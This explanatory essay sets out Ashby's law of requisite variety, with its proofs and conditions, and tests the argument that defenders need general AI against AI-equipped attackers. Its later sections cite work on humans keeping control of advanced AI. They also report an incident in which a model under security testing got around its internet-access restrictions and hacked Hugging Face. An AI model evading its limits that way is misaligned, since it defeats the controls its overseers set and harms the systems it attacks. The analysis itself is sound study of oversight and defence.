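# Ashby's law of requisite variety and whether defenders need general AI

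## Regulation, disturbance and variety

The law of requisite variety, from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), is a theorem about regulation, which means keeping something within safe limits despite outside disturbances. It limits how steady a regulator can hold outcomes, given the number of different disturbances it faces and the number of different responses it can make. Ashby wrote mainly for biologists, but one can also read the law as an argument about artificial intelligence, because a defender is a kind of regulator and an attack is a kind of disturbance. On this reading, attackers whose AI can turn to almost any task will produce more kinds of attack than specialised defensive tools can answer. Judging that argument requires Ashby's terms, which have more exact meanings than they do in everyday use.

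Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist. According to the Science Museum Group's *Ashby, William Ross 1903–1972*, he studied zoology at Cambridge, qualified in medicine and spent three decades in psychiatric posts, including research director at Barnwood House, a private institution in Gloucester. He first took up theory as a way to relax. In 1928 he started a journal of ideas about the organisation of the nervous system, which filled 25 notebooks by his death, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby*. In March 1948 he successfully tested the homeostat, an electro-mechanical device that could adapt its own behaviour. He demonstrated it in 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, where the early cyberneticians met. He ended his career at the University of Illinois.

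Ashby adopts the mathematician Norbert Wiener's definition of cybernetics as "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine". It studies how things behave, whether they are made of nerves, cogs or circuits. Ashby gives the example of a rabbit's egg. Biologists had long asked why the egg grows, and found their answers in the supply of energy. A cybernetician takes the growth for granted and asks why the egg becomes a rabbit rather than a dog or a fish, which the energy supply would also allow. The method is to set out everything that could happen and then look for whatever narrows it down. This suits security, where the range of attacks that could come next matters more than last week's attack. Ashby cautions, however, that a parallel between two fields can suggest results in either but cannot prove them. Anyone who applies his vocabulary to computers has to translate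 it term by term.

### A water bath and a mail server

One of Ashby's simplest examples is a water bath with a thermostat. The bath's temperature is its essential variable, E, the quantity that has to stay within limits. The acceptable set, which Ashby writes as η, is the temperatures between 36 and 37°C. A disturbance is anything that might drive the temperature out of that range, such as added cold water, a draught across the surface or a cold object put into the bath. D is the set of all such disturbances.

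Some machinery between D and E reduces D's effect on E. Ashby first treats it as a single block and a chapter later divides it into the regulator, R, which chooses a response, and the table, T, which is whatever the regulator has to take as given. In the bath, R is the thermostat with its switch, and T includes the power of the heater, the volume of water and the rate at which heat leaks through the walls. D takes a value, R takes a value that depends on D's, and T determines an outcome from the pair. The outcome either lies in η or does not, and then the next disturbance arrives. T is called the table because it can be written as one, with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in every cell. In the draught's row, the cell for "heater off" might read 34°C and the cell for "heater on" 36.5°C.

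(A real thermostat reads the water and not the draught, so it acts only after a little of the disturbance has got through. Ashby gives regulators of that sort a chapter of their own. The simple scheme lets R know the disturbance in time to answer it.)

Somebody also has to decide which states belong to η. Ashby gives the example of a mouse trying to escape from a cat. The mouse counts as having survived whether it ends up crouching or stretched out, with two ears or one, but not if it is in four separate pieces. Survival means staying within a chosen subset of states, and Ashby says we choose that subset for practical convenience. E can also consist of several quantities. For an aeroplane's automatic pilot, it consists of yaw, pitch and roll, and all three must be within limits.

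A company's mail server under attack fits the same scheme:

| Term | Water bath | Mail server |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance (D) | Cold water, a draught, a cold object | A flood of connections, a run of password guesses, an attachment carrying malware, a malformed message that exploits a bug |
| Regulator (R) | The thermostat and its switch | The administrators, and the filters and monitoring tools that choose responses for them |
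| Table (T) | Heater power, volume of water, heat loss | The server's software and hardware, the rules by which mail systems exchange messages, the habits of the staff |
| Essential variables (E) | Temperature | Delivery of mail, access to mailboxes, control of the machine |
| Acceptable set (η) | 36–37°C | Mail arrives within the hour, only owners read their mailboxes, only administrators run commands |

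In the row for password guessing, one employee might have a weak password. If the regulator does nothing, a stranger will soon be reading that employee's mail, which is an outcome outside η. If the regulator locks the account after five wrong guesses, the mailbox stays private, though its owner is inconvenienced for a morning. Mail that arrives twenty minutes late is minor damage, like the mouse's missing ear, whereas a stranger with an administrator's rights is much closer to the mouse in four pieces.

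The table, T, is harder to specify for the server than for the bath. During an attack the defender works with the server's code as it stands, so the code belongs to T, just as the heat capacity of water does in the bath example. But people wrote that code and could have written it differently. If an administrator can repair a bug within minutes of seeing someone exploit it, repair is one of the available responses, and R can alter what was a fixed feature of T. This difficulty seldom arises with the bath, because nobody can change the physics of water. The two cases also differ in that an attacker has aims and a draught does not, but Ashby's scheme treats both simply as sources of values for D.

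### Counting variety

Ashby's measure of how much there is to regulate is variety, the number of distinguishable elements in a set. A string of twelve letters that uses only a, b and c has a variety of three. Often it is handier to take the logarithm to base 2 of that number, and then the unit is the bit:

V = log₂ N

where N is the number of distinguishable states. A dial with 8 positions has a variety of 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A semaphore signaller has two arms, and each can take any of 8 positions whatever the other is doing, so the pair has 8 × 8 = 64 states, or 6 bits. The counts multiply and the bits add. A set with a single member has a variety of 0 bits, since the logarithm of 1 is 0, and in Ashby's usage such a set has no variety at all.

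The numbers of states multiply only if the parts are independent. If a rod joined the two arms so that they always moved together, the pair would have only 8 states, the same as one arm. The same arithmetic applies to people's ability to distinguish things. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish 8 breeds of chick but not their sex, while his wife can tell their sex but not their breed. He supplies 3 bits and she supplies 1, so together they can sort the chicks into 16 classes.

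Variety also depends on the observer. From a distance, an observer can see that one semaphore arm is up and the other is down but cannot tell which arm is which. The 64 positions then reduce to 36 distinguishable ones, a little over 5 bits. Ashby concludes that variety is not a property of the set alone, and that one may have to specify the observer to define it.

The variety of messages a mail server can receive depends on which differences the observer counts. A message of 1,000 bytes is a string of 8,000 binary digits, so there are 2 to the power of 8,000 possible messages of that length, a variety of 8,000 bits. A filter that compares messages byte by byte distinguishes all of them. An administrator who cares only about what a message does to the server might sort them into four classes (harmless, a nuisance, able to crash the machine, able to take it over), which is a variety of 2 bits.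 Both counts are correct, but they answer different questions. Saying that attackers have enormous variety is therefore of little use to a defender until someone specifies which differences between attacks call for a different response.

### Blocking the flow of variety

In Ashby's account, a good regulator blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances to the essential variables. Suppose a buyer tests two water baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. The first record rises and falls, and a reader could work out from it roughly when the cold came. The second is nearly flat. Ashby picks the second bath because its record gives no information about what happened to it. An air-conditioner passes the same test if a person in the room with the blinds drawn cannot tell that the day outside has turned hot.

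Another of Ashby's stories shows the link between variety and information. A prisoner's wife wants to let her husband know whether the police have caught his confederate. She isn't allowed to send a message, so she asks to send a cup of coffee. The warder suspects that the couple agreed on a code beforehand. The signal might be whether the coffee has sugar, so he adds plenty and tells the prisoner that he has. It might be whether there is a spoon, so he removes any spoon. Each time he cuts a set of possibilities down to one, which carries 0 bits. The thermostat blocks information about the weather in a similar way. If an unregulated bath could end up at any whole degree from 22 to 37, its temperature would have 16 possible values, or 4 bits. A thermostat that keeps it at 36 or 37 leaves 2 values, or 1 bit, so the water's temperature carries much less information about the draughts.

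If a mail server is well defended, employees who open their inboxes on Monday cannot tell whether anyone attacked it over the weekend, but the administrators very likely can. The server's logs may record every connection and every failed password, just as the electricity meter on the water bath would show when the heater had to work. Ashby allows information to flow freely to other variables so long as it does not reach the essential ones.

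Ashby requires a good regulator to keep outcomes within close limits, and those limits must coincide with the desired ones. Quick summaries of his idea often omit the second requirement. Holding a bath at 20°C all day would block as much variety as holding it at 36.5°C, but would be no use to anyone who wanted a warm bath. Similarly, an unplugged mail server delivers the same outcome, no mail, under every network attack. For a defender, the second requirement is often the harder one to meet, because the server has to keep accepting messages from strangers.

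The blocking itself can take very different forms, from a tortoise's shell to a fencer's parry, and Ashby counts both as defence.

### The attack surface and two kinds of AI

A system's attack surface is the set of places where disturbances can reach it. *Attack surface*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines these as the points on the boundary of a system or its environment where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the mail server, they include the network port that accepts incoming messages, the webmail login page, the program that opens attachments and the administrators' remote access. Attack surface differs from variety, which counts distinguishable moves rather than places. The port that accepts messages is one point on the surface, but all of those 1,000-byte messages can arrive through it.

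Either side might use narrow or general AI. Narrow AI can do one kind of task or work in one domain. General AI can handle tasks across most domains, including unfamiliar ones. These terms describe the range of tasks a system can do rather than how well it does them, so a narrow system may still outperform every human at its one task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rank the generality of AI systems on a scale from 0 to 5. A level 1 system, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, masters one specific task and cannot transfer that skill even to a closely related task. A level 2 system handles a group of related tasks, such as those a Waymo driverless car performs on the road. Level 3 systems work across several domains, and they place ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at this level. A level 4 system succeeds in most domains of human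 thought, and a level 5 system in all of them. The two chatbots date from 2022 and 2024, and current models are much more general.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, presents this scale as a reply to an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues (2023), which had only two classes, narrow and general. Systems in the general class could also do things like learn new skills. Both ideas are useful for thinking about defence. Levels 1 and 2 are plainly narrow, and "most domains" describes level 4 and above, which leaves level 3 open to dispute. The ability to learn a new skill is likely to matter when an attack is unlike any the defender has met before.

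An ordinary spam filter is narrow. It sorts messages and isn't designed to detect a caller impersonating the finance director. An attacker could use a single general AI to search the server's code for bugs, write convincing letters to the staff and look for a weakly protected supplier whose messages the company trusts.

If only general AI can defend against general AI, then every hospital, bank and water company has to run such systems or depend on someone who does, and has to trust them with what it most needs to protect. If narrower means are enough, those institutions can defend themselves with tools that are easier to test and confine, and people without access to the strongest models still have some means of defense.

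In Ashby's terms, the attacker's AI enlarges the set of disturbances (D), and the defender still has to keep the essential variables (E) within the acceptable range (η). This raises the question of whether the regulator must also be a general AI.

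## The law of requisite variety, its proof and its conditions

Ashby derives his law from a game, and he asks readers to forget about regulation until the proof is finished. Two players, D and R, can both see a table. D picks a row, then R sees D's choice and picks a column. The cell where the row and column cross gives the outcome. In the first version, R wins if the outcome is *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
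|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force *b* every time, or *c*, and Ashby calls this complete control of the outcome. But R needs all three moves and has to see D's move before choosing its own. If R always played α, rows 1, 2 and 3 would give *b*, *a* and *c*, so D would choose the outcome.

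After the proof, Ashby returns to regulation, with disturbances as the rows and responses as the columns. In the game, R always sees D's full move before responding, an advantage that real regulators often lack. Ashby mentions a driver who can't see the disturbance properly through a wet windscreen, and a helmsman who can see the danger but can't steer away from it because the rudder has stuck. The law limits what even a perfectly informed R can do, so it also holds for these regulators.

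### Counting the outcomes

Very little is true of every possible table, so Ashby adds the condition that no outcome may appear twice in the same column. The same response to a different disturbance then always gives a different outcome, so R has to change moves whenever D does to keep the outcome the same. His example has nine disturbances and three moves. The right-hand column lists one set of choices that leaves R with as few different outcomes as this table allows, and is not part of the game itself.

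| | α | β | γ | A best choice for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | f | f | k | γ, for *k* |
| **2** | k | e | f | α, for *k* |
| **3** | m | k | a | β, for *k* |
| **4** | b | b | b | α, for *b* |
| **5** | c | q | c | α, for *c* |
| **6** | h | h | m | α, for *h* |
| **7** | j | d | d | α, for *j* |
| **8** | a | p | j | γ, for *j* |
| **9** | l | n | h | γ, for *h* |

Suppose R picks one column for each row, aiming for as few different outcomes as possible, and D then plays every row at least once. Each outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns, so it can be the result for at most three rows. The nine rows therefore produce at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes.

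The argument works for a table of any size. If it has r rows and c columns, and no column repeats an outcome, then each outcome can serve for at most c rows, and R cannot get by with fewer than r/c outcomes. (Ashby's own version goes down the table. To keep the outcome the same, R has to switch to a new column at every row, and after c rows there are no new columns left.)

R may not be able to get the number of outcomes as low as r/c. In the nine-row table, *k* covers rows 1, 2 and 3, but row 4 contains only *b* and row 5 only *c* and *q*, and none of these three letters appears in any other row. R can use *h* for rows 6 and 9 and *j* for rows 7 and 8, so the minimum is five outcomes. The count rules out two outcomes, but whether three are possible depends on how the letters are arranged.

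Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, all in bits, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator with 8 responses (3 bits) that faces 64 disturbances (6 bits) cannot reduce the variety of outcomes below 3 bits, or 8 outcomes. Each doubling of responses can remove at most one more bit, and holding everything to a single outcome would take 64 responses. Ashby's slogan for the law is that only variety can destroy variety. He thinks the law is hardly worth stating in small cases. For example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects each need a different exposure and distance obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

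The inequality gives a minimum for V_O, but *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), a survey of systems thinking, reverses it to V_O ≤ V_D − V_R and infers that a regulator with more moves than there are disturbances counters them perfectly. A table with two rows refutes this. If row 1 reads *a*, *b*, *c* and row 2 reads *d*, *e*, *f*, R has three moves against two disturbances but cannot produce the same outcome for both.

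The law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for good regulation, as Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) emphasise in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*. A system can have a different response for every condition and still give the wrong ones. Its variety may also be poorly organised. They point out that an army of ants may have more fine-grained complexity than its surroundings, but can move a large object only if the ants coordinate. They therefore propose a stricter version of the law, in which a system must match its environment at every scale, from single components to the whole. By this standard, a company would fail if a thousand employees could each delete a suspicious message but nobody had the authority to disconnect the server.

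### The same law in terms of entropy

Counting treats every disturbance as equally important, although a mail server meets password guesses far more often than it meets a new kind of exploit. To allow for this, Ashby proves the law again using entropy, the measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in his theory of communication. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

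H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Four equally likely kinds of attack have an entropy of 2 bits, the same as their variety. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits, because an observer can now guess correctly more than one time in four. Entropy is 0 when one value is certain and greatest when all values are equally likely. When they are equally likely, entropy reduces to variety (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001, *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*).

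The proof also needs conditional entropy. H(R|D), read as "the entropy of R given D", is the average uncertainty about R's move that remains for someone who already knows D's. The condition on the table now becomes a statement about uncertainty. With R's move fixed, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so the outcome must be at least as uncertain as the disturbance:

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R)

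The total uncertainty about the pair D and R is the same whichever of them one learns first:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

Putting H(E|R) in place of H(D|R) can only make the right-hand side larger or leave it unchanged:

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R)

On average, learning R's move cannot make anyone less certain about the outcome, so H(E|R) is at most H(E). Replacing the one with the other and rearranging gives

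H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

If R always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, then H(R|D) is 0 and the minimum is H(D) − H(R), which has the same form as before. If R picks moves at random, H(R|D) equals H(R), so the two terms cancel and the minimum stays at H(D). For example, an administrator who picks at random from a hundred responses to an alarm might as well have only one.

The counting version of the law has no term for how much the regulator's response depends on the disturbance. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) notes that this quantity, H(R) − H(R|D), is the mutual information between regulator and disturbance. It measures how much an observer could learn about the disturbance by watching the response. A regulator can remove at most that much uncertainty from the outcomes, however many moves it has.

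The three-by-three game shows how losing information weakens R's control. Suppose D picks each row a third of the time, so that H(D) is about 1.58 bits. If R sees every row, it can hold the outcome at *a*, and H(E) is 0. Now suppose R can't tell row 2 from row 3 and answers both with α. R's moves then have an entropy of only 0.92 bits, so by the law H(E) must be at least 0.67 bits. It is actually 0.92 bits, because the outcome is *a* two-thirds of the time and *c* the rest. R still has three moves and knows what each does, but it can use only two because it can't tell those rows apart.

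*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes much the same distinction in words. It separates what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do given its sensing and other constraints (effective variety), and applies Ashby's law to the second. Heylighen and Joslyn treat H(R|D) as a measure of the regulator's ignorance and add a "law of requisite knowledge", which says that a regulator must also know which action goes with which disturbance. They credit the cybernetician Arvid Aulin with extending the law in this way, although H(R|D) already appears in Ashby's 1956 derivation.

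### Shannon's Theorem 10

Ashby writes in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (reprinted 1991) that he found the law while working on biology and only later noticed that it was related to Shannon's Theorem 10. The theorem concerns a message sent over a noisy line. An observer who sees both the line's input and output sends corrections to the receiver over a separate channel, and the theorem gives the capacity this channel must have.

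In one of Shannon's examples, 1,000 binary digits arrive every second and 1 in 100 is wrong. To correct them, the observer has to indicate which digits are wrong, which Shannon calculates takes 81 bits per second. He calls this quantity the equivocation, the uncertainty about what was sent that remains after the signal arrives. The theorem, quoted in full in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Shannon's Tenth Theorem*, states that a correction channel with at least this capacity can be used to correct "all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors", and that this is impossible with any less capacity.

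In Ashby's translation, the noise is the disturbance and the correction channel is the regulator. The message has zero entropy because the regulator tries to keep the essential variables constant. Ashby concludes that the regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

One of Ashby's exercises applies the law to a general who faces an army of ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, against the enemy's 10 million. Better intelligence would not be enough, because he dictates his orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, a total of only 360,000 bits. If each manoeuvre needs its own reply, he cannot achieve complete regulation, however good a strategist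 he is.

*What is a Systems Approach?* calls the law a restatement of Shannon's Theorem 10, but only half of the theorem applies to Ashby's regulator. Shannon proves that a channel that is too small must fail and that a large enough one can succeed. The second half holds because engineers can design the code and the correcting device. Ashby's regulator has to work with a given table, which may not contain the desired outcome.

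Later work on control found a limit similar to Ashby's. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* compares a controller that measures the system with one that acts without measuring it, called open-loop control. The extra entropy that the measuring controller can remove, in bits, is at most the information it gathers. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* describes this limit as at most one bit of improvement for each bit of information. An open-loop controller may still remove some entropy, and how much depends on the system, or in Ashby's game on whether the columns repeat outcomes.

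### When a column repeats an outcome

Another of Ashby's tables, with five disturbances and four moves, does not meet the condition. Its right-hand column lists the winning moves for a player who wants *a*.

| | α | β | γ | δ | Moves that give *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | d | a | a | γ or δ |
| **2** | a | d | a | d | α or γ |
| **3** | d | a | a | a | β, γ or δ |
| **4** | d | b | a | b | only γ |
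| **5** | d | a | b | d | only β |

R can always get *a* with two moves, by playing γ against rows 1 to 4 and β against row 5. The plain law would have ruled this out, because it requires at least 5/2 outcomes, and therefore three, when R has two moves against five disturbances. If D never played row 5, R could play γ every time without looking at D's move.

If R wants *c*, however, none of the four moves helps, because *c* isn't in the table. If R wants *b*, R can get it in rows 1, 4 and 5 but not in rows 2 and 3. The number of disturbances and the number of responses don't change from game to game, but R's prospects range from certain success to certain failure.

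Ashby extends the law to cover repeats. Suppose an outcome can appear up to k times in a column. It can then serve for up to k rows in each of the c columns, or kc rows in all, so R needs at least r/kc outcomes. In logarithms,

V_O ≥ V_D − log₂ k − V_R

(The book prints "log V_R" at the end, which must be a slip because V_R is already a logarithm.) The plain law is the special case in which k is 1 and log k is 0. In the five-row table, *a* appears four times in column γ, so k is 4. A player with one move can't reduce the number of outcomes below 5/4, which rounds up to two, and playing γ throughout gives two, *a* and *b*. For a player with two moves the minimum is one outcome, which R can achieve.

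The entropy version changes in the same way. If fixing R's move leaves the outcome up to K bits less uncertain than the disturbance, so that H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K, the steps of the earlier proof lead to

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

Heylighen and Joslyn describe K as the effect of buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances, for example by a car's shock absorbers or the insulated wall of a heated room. Ashby says this sort of blocking is occasionally enough for survival by itself, but more commonly the regulator has to do the rest. How much buffering helps a defence depends on how large K can be and on whether the outcome repeated in the column is safe. In the five-row table, column α repeats *d* three times, which does not help a player who wants *a*.

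A regulator rarely needs one exact outcome, which loosens the requirement further. If m outcomes are acceptable, and each can be reached in up to kc rows, R can keep every outcome acceptable only if kmc is at least r. The regulator with 8 responses and 64 disturbances could not reduce the number of outcomes below 8, but it succeeds if all 8 are acceptable.

Another of Ashby's exercises has both features. A butler is expecting a dinner guest and doesn't know which of three people it will be. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can please whoever comes by serving gin to Mrs B and sherry to either of the men. Two drinks are enough for three possible guests because the butler cares only whether the guest is content, and the sherry column contains "content" twice.

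The no-repeat condition therefore fails whenever there are more than two disturbances and outcomes are sorted only into acceptable and unacceptable, because a column with three or more rows and only two possible entries must repeat an entry. A table that records only whether a server survived is an example. A finer description of the outcomes might satisfy the condition, but many of those outcomes would probably be acceptable, which would loosen the requirement again through m.

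### Is it a law at all?

The popular version of the law leaves all this out. A dictionary entry on the Principia Cybernetica site, *Law of Requisite Variety*, requires the variety in the regulator to be "equal to or greater than the variety in the system being regulated". *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a paper on AI agents, states the inequality without k or K and concludes that a regulator with a smaller state space than its environment "cannot neutralize all disturbances". But in the five-row table, R has fewer moves than D and still neutralises all five disturbances, using only two of its moves.

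In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a Principia Cybernetica Web page, Heylighen and Joslyn write that this strong form ignores K and "does not hold in general". Their counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions. They still advise maximising a system's internal variety, on the grounds that the disturbances it could meet are unlimited. That advice may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from the inequality, which allows for a larger K instead of more variety.

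The strong form holds if disturbances are counted differently. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam count two states of the environment as one if they don't require different responses. The five-row table then has only two disturbances for a player who wants *a*, "rows 1 to 4" and "row 5", and R needs two moves to match them. But this version gives R very little information, because nobody can count the disturbances until they have worked out which responses deal with which rows. *What is a Systems Approach?* uses the same convention, and says in a footnote that it "does a lot of the work" in the law. Counting thousands of attack variants separately and then applying the strong form to that number mixes the two conventions.

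*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) goes further and calls the idea "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". Dewhurst argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore many phenomena that contradict it, and may overlook options when they design controllers. In the five-row table, for example, a designer who believed that five disturbances always need five responses would build a fifth response, even though the existing γ and β are enough.

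Ashby would have accepted much of the charge. He writes that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a statement about arrangements in a rectangular table, and he compares it to the "theorem" that four objects can form a square and three cannot. No new device or advance in AI could overthrow it. No phenomenon can contradict it either, because if a regulator does better than V_D − V_R, its table must have had repeats. It is fair to call the law a tautology in the sense that every theorem is one, but theorems can still be useful. Dewhurst's objection has more force against people who apply the law without checking its conditions.

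Whether the conditions hold in a particular case is an empirical question, and Ashby sometimes passes over it quickly. He responds to the common claim that Hitler had total control over Germany by saying that, as far as regulation goes, the law limits that control to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He adds that the future must test whether this is true. Such a test would check the assumption that German society was a table without repeats, in which every disturbance called for a separate response from one man, rather than the theorem itself. For a mail server, testing the conditions means finding out what each attack does to the software under each possible response, and how often a single response gives a safe outcome against many attacks.

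## The argument that defenders need general AI

Most people who argue that defenders need AI as broad as the attackers' AI never mention Ashby, and most people who apply his law to AI are writing about human oversight. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument in his terms. The version below is a reconstruction, which combines claims that different people have made separately:

1. Attackers who have general AI can produce very many kinds of attack, across many domains.
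2. A defender must have at least as much variety as the attacks.
3. Only general AI has that much variety.
4. Nothing else lowers the variety that the defender has to match.

Therefore, defenders need general AI.

### Why the conclusion needs all four premises

If premise 1 is false and attackers use general AI only to send familiar attacks more cheaply, a company whose filters already stop those attacks may need more or faster filters, but not general AI. If premise 3 is false, several narrow tools might have enough responses between them, as Ashby's farmer and his wife could together sort chicks that neither could sort alone. Premise 4 usually goes unstated. If the company replaces the program that opens attachments with one that can only display plain text, every attachment carrying malware has the same harmless outcome, and nobody has to match the variety of the malware.

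Ashby's law bears only on premise 2. It is a theorem about tables, so nobody can use it to find out how many attacks there are, what AI can do, or what else might protect a server. Premise 2 also needs conditions. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column and m outcomes are acceptable, the requirement on the defender is

V_R ≥ V_D − log₂ k − log₂ m

and premise 2 leaves out the last two terms. Suppose there are 4,096 kinds of attack (12 bits) and only one acceptable outcome. If no response gives that outcome against more than one attack, the defender needs 4,096 responses. If each response can give it against as many as 64 attacks, the minimum drops to 64 responses, or 6 bits. Premise 2 therefore depends on premise 4, which amounts to saying that k and m are close to 1 and that the attacks are as numerous as they look.

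Counting disturbances by the responses they require, as Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam do, would make premise 2 true by definition. But premise 1 would then have to mean that attackers can produce very many attacks that each need a different response. A million malware samples are not evidence of that if a single setting blocks them all.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that defenders need general AI, not that it is enough. They also do not establish whether the general AI has to be running when an attack arrives or could do its work beforehand.

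### An early application to cybersecurity

Adams, Hitefield and colleagues applied the law to computer defence in *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013), before general AI was a practical concern. They report finding no earlier academic work that specifically applied cybernetics to cybersecurity. They address what they call the "cyber cycle", in which attackers scan a network and break in, defenders detect the attack and patch the hole, and the attackers start scanning again.

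Their main example is a public shop kiosk where customers place online orders. In the simplest description, the kiosk is either clean or infected, and the regulator restarts it whenever it detects malicious activity. A determined hacker could eventually install malware that survives a restart, making the regulator useless. Adams and colleagues conclude that as systems grow more complex, the law requires a regulator with "equal or greater variety". Since some exploit or trick will always be unknown, they consider any regulator deficient.

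The kiosk example doesn't really show this. Restarting is a single response, but it removes every infection that can't survive a restart, however many there are. It fails against the persistent malware because the table lists that outcome as "infected". Reinstalling the software from a trusted copy might remove that malware and thousands of similar programs. The defender lacked a response that worked, which is a different problem from having fewer responses than attacks.

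Adams and colleagues look for ways to reduce the variety that a regulator faces. One is "constrained variety", which means letting fewer disturbances into the system, for example by using firewalls and access controls. They illustrate constraint with one of Ashby's exercises. A string of ten digits, each from 1 to 4, has 1,048,576 possible values, or 20 bits. If neighbouring digits may differ by no more than one, only 21,892 strings remain, or 14.4 bits. Adams and colleagues think constraint helps but isn't enough alone. They point to the Stuxnet worm and the WikiLeaks disclosures, in which isolating sensitive networks from the internet did not block the routes that relied on people's behaviour. They would also have defenders constantly change their own systems, so that whatever an attacker learned from last week's scan is out of date and the attacker has to cope with variety too.

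### Advanced AI as the disturbance

Some writers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, apply the law differently, treating advanced AIs as the disturbance and humans as the regulator. In one scenario, people supervise an AI that reports to them truthfully and asks for a decision whenever it is unsure. As the system grows, its questions may come faster than people can think, and people would then have to speed up their own thinking or give up control. They could avoid this choice if the number of decisions that matter stayed about the same while everything else grew, or if they could convey what they want in a finite set of instructions.

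Academic papers have used the law in a similar way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* applies it to whether people can keep control of AI systems. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents inside companies, uses it to discuss the limits of human oversight. The paper cites an argument that a one-off audit has the wrong kind of variety to control a fleet of agents that choose their own paths.

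These uses raise a problem for the argument about defence. If a regulator must always match the variety of what it regulates, then a hospital that installs a general AI to fight off attackers also acquires a new source of disturbances that its staff lack the variety to regulate. Anyone who accepts premise 2 without exceptions has to explain how people would control the AI. If people could control it, perhaps by restricting what it can access, then regulation doesn't always require matching variety.

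### The symmetry thesis

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, another LessWrong post, comes closest to making the complete argument, though it doesn't mention Ashby. It concerns misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with human interests and which could pose an existential threat. The thesis is that an aligned AI needs broadly all of these systems' capabilities to hold them off indefinitely. The writer calls this "not well argued for" and possibly too strong, and offers three mechanisms that might make it true.

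Hackers and security staff both have to understand programming, operating systems and networks, and how these come to have weaknesses. Both also have to search for vulnerabilities, since a defender can't rely on learning from attacks if a single failure would do too much damage. Finally, a lopsided conflict can contain evenly matched fights. An occupying army and a guerrilla force have very different resources, but when two groups of their soldiers meet, both need marksmanship and tactical skill.

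Only the evenly matched fights closely resemble premise 2, and they arise only where the defender has to meet the attacker directly. The need for shared knowledge instead matches Heylighen and Joslyn's law of requisite knowledge. Defenders can search for vulnerabilities before any attack, while they can still change the software.

The writer concedes that the thesis might be false in one way. An attacker needs only one vulnerability, so a defender has to ensure that there are none. But the defender may not have to look for them one by one, because a few general countermeasures can rule out whole categories. The post's example is formally verified software, which has been mathematically proved to be free of certain faults. Producing it takes very different abilities from hacking. This exception contradicts premise 4, but the post still ends with the claim that "we cannot build weak AI to defend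 against strong AI". That claim is also stronger than the thesis, which is more about the breadth of the defender's abilities than their strength. The writer has already allowed that a defender might need a lower level of each capability than the attacker has.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists asymmetries that favour each side. Attackers need only one success, and they choose their targets, timing and goals. But they have to penetrate all the defences, and defenders determine the digital terrain. Much of that terrain belongs to Ashby's table, T. Besides adding responses, a defender may therefore be able to redesign the table, which soldiers in a firefight can rarely do.

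### Strong models or special tools

A version of this conclusion entered policy debates in 2026. In an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included technology companies, argues that governments should not restrict defenders' access to the most capable models. He assumes that sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models whatever the law says, so the question is whether defenders can have them too.

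Williamson's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During a security test, an OpenAI model got around its restrictions on internet access and hacked the platform. Hugging Face asked a commercial frontier model for help, but its safety guardrails blocked the request. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers and successfully used it to investigate the attack. Williamson takes this to show that AI defence matches AI offence when guardrails don't interfere.

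A single incident is weak evidence for such a general rule, but it does show that a general model can be useful in an emergency, when nobody has time to build a special tool. The frontier model was no help and the freely available one was good enough, so the incident more strongly supports a demand for models that will assist defenders than a demand for the most capable models.

Anthropic had already given selected organisations access to the then unreleased Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work under its Project Glasswing, according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*. The forum post *the dual use gap* accepts that defenders probably need AI for tasks such as reviewing code, but its writer worries about who will get it. A leading AI company can hire incident responders and build its own monitoring, but most organisations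 can't.

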